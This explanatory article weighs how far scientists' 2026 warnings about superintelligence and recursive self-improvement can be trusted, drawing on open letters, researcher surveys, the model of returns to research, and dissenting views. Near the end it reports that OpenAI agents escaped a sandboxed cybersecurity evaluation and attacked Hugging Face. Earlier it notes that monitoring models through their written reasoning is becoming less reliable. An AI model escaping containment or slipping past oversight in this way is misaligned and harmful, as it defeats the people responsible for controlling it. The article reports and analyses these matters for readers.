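# How Much Weight Should Scientists' Warnings About Superintelligence and Self-Improving AI Carry?

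## What have scientists warned about, and who has issued the warnings?

Since 2023, many prominent AI researchers have publicly warned that AI systems could soon become too capable for people to control. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on neural networks behind today's systems. Others work, or worked until recently, at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. The warnings differ widely, but three terms appear in nearly all of them.

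Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Nobody has built such a system. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, gave the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. A system that only outperformed each person individually at nearly every mental task would seem to qualify too.

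Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn do the same work better. Definitions differ in how much human involvement they allow. Fortune (2026) described it as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* uses the term for systems that build their successors with little human input. The process has arguably begun under the looser definition, since AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies, but it has not begun under the stricter one. The meaning of a warning that recursive self-improvement is close therefore depends on how much work the speaker expects humans still to be doing.

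An intelligence explosion happens when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Recursive self-improvement could lead to one, but it could also proceed slowly or gradually stall.

### The warnings from 1951 to 2026

The worry is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines would fairly quickly surpass human abilities, and he expected them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people might be unable to intervene once a fast machine was running, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could, in words quoted by CBS News, "surpass all the intellectual activities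 of any man, however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. All three men were reasoning about what a thinking machine could do if somebody built one, and they had no evidence about when or whether anybody would.

Public campaigns began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. People signed it for various reasons. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads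 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with very different views could sign it.

The October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its backers. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 70,000 signers, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That number indicates public support for a ban, but it is a poor guide to what AI researchers think because signing required no knowledge of AI.

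In 2026, the warnings came increasingly from inside AI companies, and their focus narrowed to recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic published an account of how much of the company's research its AI system, Claude, was already doing. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet reached recursive self-improvement but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company said it would favour a pause only if several well-resourced companies, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions.

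Staff at Anthropic and its rivals followed in late July with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and more than 1,200 two days later, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, among the signers.

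These people, who number more than a thousand, agree that the risk is real and that nobody yet has the ability to brake AI development. The Decoder pointed out that they asked for that ability, without calling for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. In the text, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter, they concede that the size of any speed-up is hard to predict. So counting them as forecasters of an intelligence explosion would be a mistake.

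In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He was also concerned because OpenAI's main method of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer, and its evaluations show that it can rely on this method less and less. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, since he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Fortune (2026) compared the essay with a second OpenAI post, in which the company said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki is extrapolating from a trend,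 and OpenAI's current systems are still some way short of recursive self-improvement.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he gave recursive self-improvement as his reason for leaving. His argument was narrower than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making this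 decision alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue what people actually want. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

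### The fullest version of the argument

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) gives readers much more to examine than social media posts do. It lays out a mechanism, puts numbers on it and lists what could stop it. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

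Their mechanism is a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. The authors focus on software (algorithms, data, training methods) because a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

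Such a workforce could be equivalent to 20 million human researchers, according to one estimate that allows for a factor of ten either way. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models process. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate divides the first figure by the second. It assumes AI systems that match human experts at research and cost no more to run than today's, which no company has yet.

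A huge workforce does not guarantee acceleration, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The authors measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce.

- If r is below 1, the doubled workforce achieves less than another doubling in the same time. Progress slows.
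- If r is exactly 1, the extra labour just offsets the extra difficulty, and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, for as long as r stays there.

The authors assume that software quality, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1.

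The values of r come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the subfields, the estimates of λ and β average 1.40 and 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

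That result depends heavily on its inputs. The 90% credible intervals around the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend well below 1, so the data also fit a future in which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge further weaknesses. Computing power grew alongside software in the years they studied, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r would be lower. Other omissions, such as improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, bias the estimates downward. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing in a field as a stand-in for research labour. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than the growth at issue here.

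Diminishing returns are the first of four frictions that the authors discuss. The second is a shortage of inputs, especially computing power for experiments. Based on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it does, and the authors call the evidence mixed. Training data could also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow work in the real world. The third friction is tasks that resist automation and delay everything else. The fourth is time, because a large training run can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' ability. The authors have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation and no direct evidence about time.

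They conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. Their evidence supports this modest claim, but it would not support a claim that an explosion is more likely than not. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that they regard one as far from certain.

In the paper's other half, the authors warn that AI capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems (with human extinction as the extreme case), and that whoever controlled the systems could escape the usual checks on power. They want governments to require reporting on automated research, develop ways to slow it, and prepare for its effects, but they do not ask for a ban.

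### Four claims that go by the name of warning

"Scientists warn" can introduce at least four claims: that something is possible, that it is likely, that it is imminent, or that people should act now. Evidence for one of them may not support the others.

Chan and colleagues mostly argue that the dangers are possible. Claims that they are likely are rarer and come with conditions. Tegmark told CBS News that if the race is completely unrestrained, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is far above 50%. Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement but gives no probability of disaster. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at "more than 10%," a minimum that leaves open whether he thinks extinction is more likely than survival. Even 10% would be an extraordinary risk for any industry to run. The Next Web rightly added that this is a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that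 subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements.

Hardly anyone claims that the danger is already here. Axios stressed that nobody in the September exchange was calling AI an imminent high-level threat, and Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. The dates given are "the next few years" (Marks), the end of the decade (Coxon) and the next ten years (Hubinger). Those are soon enough to matter for legislation, but they concern systems that do not exist yet.

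Chan and colleagues argue that legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, so waiting for proof before acting could mean waiting too long. People can accept that argument even if they think an intelligence explosion is improbable. They can also think one is probable and still oppose a ban, for instance because they believe that defence against dangerous AI requires better AI. How much danger to accept for the sake of the benefits is a value judgment that cannot be calculated from the equations above.

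### Who is speaking

The people issuing these warnings differ, as do their claims. Here, a technical expert is someone with a research record in building or studying AI systems, and an insider is someone who works, or recently worked, at a company that builds the most capable ones. Pachocki is both, while many academics are technical experts but not insiders.

Independent academics such as Bengio mostly argue from evidence that others can inspect. Current insiders such as Pachocki, Hubinger and Marks have seen more, but readers can't always check what they report. When Pachocki cites "internal results", he may well know something decisive, but readers cannot check it. An Axios article said it would be reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models, but also that their vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Former insiders can speak more freely about what they saw,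 but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. They include Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Company heads such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who spoke in July of a "need" to slow down, have the widest view of their own firms. They also decide what those firms do, so their statements differ in kind from a scientist's findings.

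Scholars from other fields have also issued warnings. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and the legal scholar Christoph Winter co-wrote the September paper. Parts of its argument fall within their fields more than within computer science. The equation for r comes from the economics of innovation, and the erosion of checks on power is a question for law and politics.

These categories overlap, so a job title in a headline gives readers only part of what they need to know. Korinek lists affiliations with both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Dawn Song appears on the paper as a Berkeley professor, but Stan notes, citing The Wall Street Journal, that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Hinton, now the most famous academic critic, worked at Google until 2023.

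### How a layperson can choose between experts

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans. In the same article, Tegmark said we are "so close to being outsmarted". Both have studied AI for years, and a reader who hasn't would struggle to settle their disagreement by reading the research alone.

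The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypersons should evaluate the testimony of experts and decide which of two rivals is more credible. He identified five kinds of evidence that a person can use without first becoming an expert:

1. the arguments that each side gives for its own view and against the other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. credentials, and the judgment of people qualified to assess expertise;
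4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

None of these tests is decisive. A layperson often cannot tell whether a technical premise is true, but can notice whether a speaker answers objections or ignores them. The September paper, which describes four frictions and lists doubts about r, does better on this test than most of the warnings before it. Goldman doubted that a novice should simply count the experts who agree, since followers who repeat a leader may add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that philosophers should give up the problem as Goldman framed it. Legislators and voters still have to decide what to make of Hinton, Hubinger and Mitchell with the evidence at hand, and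 Goldman's list is a workable place to begin. The next sections apply his tests to the warnings, starting with whether other AI researchers agree.

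## Do the prominent warners speak for AI researchers as a whole?

The prominent warners only partly speak for AI researchers. In the latest large survey, at least three quarters of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 1% or more, so concern about it is not a fringe view. But the estimates vary widely, and as many respondents favored faster AI development as favored slower.

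Agreement from other experts is one of Goldman's five tests. Applying it requires knowing how many researchers agree and how many had the chance to, but open letters show only how many agree.

### What a list of signatures can show

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter passed 1,250 signatures, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. To calculate the share who signed, one would need to know how many people could have. The share would be about a quarter if 5,000 people were eligible and about one in twenty if 25,000 were. It is also hard to tell why the others didn't sign, since a researcher might disagree with the letter, dislike one sentence of it, worry about an employer's reaction or never have seen it.

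A count like this shows that more than a thousand people in the industry are worried, too many to dismiss as a handful of eccentrics. But it can't show whether they are typical of their colleagues, and it is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same few sources, a problem discussed in a later section.

Collections of interviews have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the group is not representative,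 because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented.

Signing a letter also doesn't mean agreeing with all of it. In spring 2023, for *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) emailed 143 early signers of that year's letter calling for a six-month pause. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read all of it. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. Some did share the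 letter's focus on existential risk. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build such systems.

This was a class paper without peer review, and the signers who ignored the email may have had other motives. It still shows that headlines were wrong to present every signer of the pause letter as a believer in AI doom. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction is harder to misread this way because it is a single sentence, so its signers can hardly disagree with most of it.

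### What the largest surveys found

A survey solves the denominator problem by starting with a list of people to ask. AI Impacts, an American research group, ran the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, whether or not they have ever commented on risk.

AI Impacts conducted the 2023 wave in October of that year, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording also covers outcomes in which everyone survives but humans are no longer in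 charge.

Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Roughly half gave the argument at least "about even" odds of being broadly correct. "About even" covered probabilities from 41% to 60%, so some of these respondents leaned slightly against it.

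AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

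| | 2023 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 15% | about 10% |
| Median estimate of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question | 51%, three wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

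The mean is well above the median in both waves because a minority gave very high numbers, so the median is the better guide to a typical respondent. The median doubled in little more than a year, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%. DailyAI reported that 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more on one of the 2023 questions, so the median for that question had already reached 10%.

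In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of 25 or more, but most respondents agree that the risk isn't negligible, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

The best-known warners are mostly more pessimistic than this. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is close to the survey's median, but he was talking about the death of all humans within a decade, while the survey question had no deadline and also counted disempowerment. The median would almost certainly be lower on a question as narrow as his. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates, including Irving's 50% and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if there is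 no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A quarter of the survey's respondents also gave estimates of 25% or above, but Irving doesn't speak for the typical respondent.

Researchers agree less with the warners about what to do. Respondents in the 2024 wave chose which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. So warners can fairly say that most of the field wants more safety research, and that about a third of it favored a slowdown at the end of 2024.

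### How the wording changes the answer

The same survey gives a good reason to be careful with all these numbers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they didn't put the chance that it could be done at 50% until 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the survey team is not sure why they are 56 years apart. Many respondents evidently have no settled date and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. There is no reason to think their estimates of the probability of extinction are much more stable.

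The choice of question also changes how worried researchers appear. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. A researcher can, without contradiction, think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

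Estimates of "catastrophe" also depend on how the word is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey that runs over several rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. The study used a far lower threshold than AI Impacts did, which makes its results sound much worse. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

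Some researchers think nobody can put a number on the risk, so a table of medians and means leaves them out. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence weak, while a third group said too little is known to make any estimate.

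### Who didn't answer

About nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 wave didn't reply. This matters mainly if their views differ from those of the respondents. In that case, the results suffer from non-response bias, and a larger sample with the same bias would not help.

In the survey, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk. If only 30% of the people who ignored the invitation see such a risk, the figure for everyone invited would be about 32%. If 60% of them do, it would be about 59%. The survey therefore can't show whether most of the people invited see a risk that high.

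Most people who attend a public event on AI risk already have some interest in the subject, and an audience at Harvard shows how large the effect of this self-selection can be. Before the event, they answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, against 5% for the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other differences contributed to the gap: the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, their question added the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey.

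An emailed survey about the future of AI should attract a less lopsided group, and Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate her method because they misunderstand it. The direction of any remaining bias is unclear. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer such a survey, which would inflate the estimates. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. If those researchers are more worried than academics, the estimates are too low as a result.

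The survey's age is a more serious problem, because respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the events that prompted the 2026 warnings. In early October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews ran a newer but small online poll of 103 researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% ruled it out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

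This suggests, but only weakly, that researchers have moved towards the warners since 2024, because the two surveys had different questions and respondents. About a quarter of the Cybernews respondents also thought that AI able to speed up its own development already exists, so many of them may have had something milder in mind than an intelligence explosion.

### Are the sceptics less familiar with the arguments?

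If researchers disagree because some haven't examined the case for concern, those researchers' scepticism should count for less. Field (2025) investigated whether this explains the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents counted as experts if they had taken graduate coursework in machine learning or had a year's professional experience, which is a fairly low bar.

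The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that it will have no goals of its own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect it to develop drives for self-preservation. The clusters are tendencies more than separate groups. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can sensibly hold both views, so the 78% is a poor measure of support for the warners.

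Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Many arguments about loss of control depend heavily on this idea. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. The 21% figure is easy to misquote because Field's abstract describes it as the share who had heard of the idea.

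The less familiar people were with the idea, the more likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the correlation was only −0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The contrast was starker for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% believed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. That group had only about 25 people, though, so the 15% is roughly four of them.

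Worry about AI may also lead people to learn the vocabulary, since those who already fear advanced AI have more reason to read about it than those who find the idea silly. Similarly, people who can explain what Mercury in retrograde means are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field's sample adds to the problem because most of its safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Their familiarity with the terms and their worry may have largely unrelated causes.

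In a small experiment by Field, respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. Their views barely changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading a warning should have had more effect, although a short excerpt gives only limited exposure to an argument. Also, 51% of respondents already expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so many of them knew the idea without knowing the term for it.

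The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some of the technical basics of machine learning, so there are gaps in knowledge on both sides. An individual sceptic who has never considered the case for concern deserves less weight on this question, but Field's data don't justify discounting sceptics as a group.

### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers directly about recursive self-improvement. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason they gave was that it would amplify every other risk, closely followed by the fear that society would not adapt in time.

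Twenty out of 25 is striking, but it can't serve as an estimate for the field because of how the team found the interviewees. Seven came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight from relevant workshops and ten from personal networks and recommendations. The team deliberately included critics and makes no claim about a consensus.

The interviews are more useful for showing the reasoning behind a simple "worried" or "not worried". Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Yet in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so several must have regarded automated AI research as a grave risk while doubting that it would lead to an explosion. Computing power was the constraint they raised most often. One doctoral student argued that AI would struggle to find ideas that change the direction of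 a field, because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. A researcher at one of the leading companies disagreed that take-off would be sudden and thought it would be a gradual process that has already begun.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. One company researcher said that people at the companies had watched confident claims that progress would stall prove false, one after another. Decades of broken promises about AI have shaped academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

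This divide is hard to interpret. Company researchers may be more convinced because they have seen more. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. The divide would exist even if company researchers had seen no extra evidence. Whatever the cause, company insiders, who issued many of the 2026 warnings, are not a representative sample of AI researchers on the question they are warning about.

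### The dissenters' reasons

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, as Field notes. LeCun argues that language models can't plan reliably because they learn mainly from text and so lack a working model of the physical world. He thinks human-level AI will need a different design, which engineers can build to pursue set objectives within fixed guardrails and improve version by version, as they did with jet engines.

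If he is right, many warnings extrapolate from the wrong kind of machine. But AI research happens largely in text and code, so a system might automate much of it without understanding the physical world very well. His guardrails would also work only if engineers could specify objectives that a very capable system can't satisfy harmfully, and the warners say nobody has solved that problem.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has a different objection. He argues that today's models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them bigger doesn't fix this. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. His point matters for recursive self-improvement because errors can accumulate when people aren't checking the process. OpenAI's admission that its agents still often need human help fits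 his view. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which fits his view less well because original mathematics takes much more than repeating the training data. Marcus doubts that superintelligence is near, but he doesn't think AI is safe. He signed the 2023 pause letter and supports strict regulation.

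*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the strongest dissent, because its argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. They argue that a powerful method changes the world only after people have turned it into products and organisations have rebuilt their work around those products, which usually takes decades. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows. In their view, people can limit that access with audits, monitoring and ordinary security, even if they never manage to give the system the right goals. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of those companies failed.

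Impressive test results don't refute this argument. It is weakest when applied to the AI companies themselves, where the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe could run for some time before slow adoption elsewhere had any effect.

One incident already counts against the claim about control. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, with about 700 of some 1,200 agents taking part, according to SMARTmania. Ordinary security failed at a company with every reason to get it right. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security also ended the attack. Information Age reported that Hugging Face contained the agents with the help of a freely available Chinese AI model. They and the warners disagree about whether the same defence would hold against a much more capable system.

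## Does knowing how to build AI qualify someone to predict where it leads?

Building AI makes researchers the best judges of whether AI can take over AI research. But the warnings also include claims about economics, computer security and politics, and specialists in those fields often know more about these. Nobody has a proven ability to estimate the probability of the whole sequence of events, from automated research to permanent catastrophe.

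Two of Goldman's tests apply here, credentials and the quality of each side's arguments. Both came up in a public quarrel in autumn 2026.

### Huang, Hinton and the 10% figure

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips companies use to train many of the most advanced AI models. In September the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

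Huang is right, and Hinton agrees with him about the number. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he described his 10% to 20% figure as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. A claim is scientific when other people can check the data and reasoning behind it. Despite Hinton's Nobel Prize, they can't check his gut feeling the way they can check the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use.

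Reports differ on which outcome Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to. Scribner described it as the chance of societal collapse and NDTV Profit as the chance of catastrophic harm. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In a 2025 interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the same range for AI taking over. These outcomes can't all be equally likely, since people could lose control of AI and survive. Reporters may have caused some of the confusion by paraphrasing, but Hinton doesn't treat the figure as a precise forecast. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he told the Guardian, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

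Huang's own number is no more scientific. Hong (2026) quotes him in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* as saying "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, according to a paraphrase by Geo.tv (2026). If so, nobody can calculate that the risk is zero. Zero is also the bolder claim, because Huang would have to rule out every route to disaster. But both men could turn out to be right, because Huang's 0% covers the years up to 2030, according to NDTV Profit, while Hinton is talking about decades.

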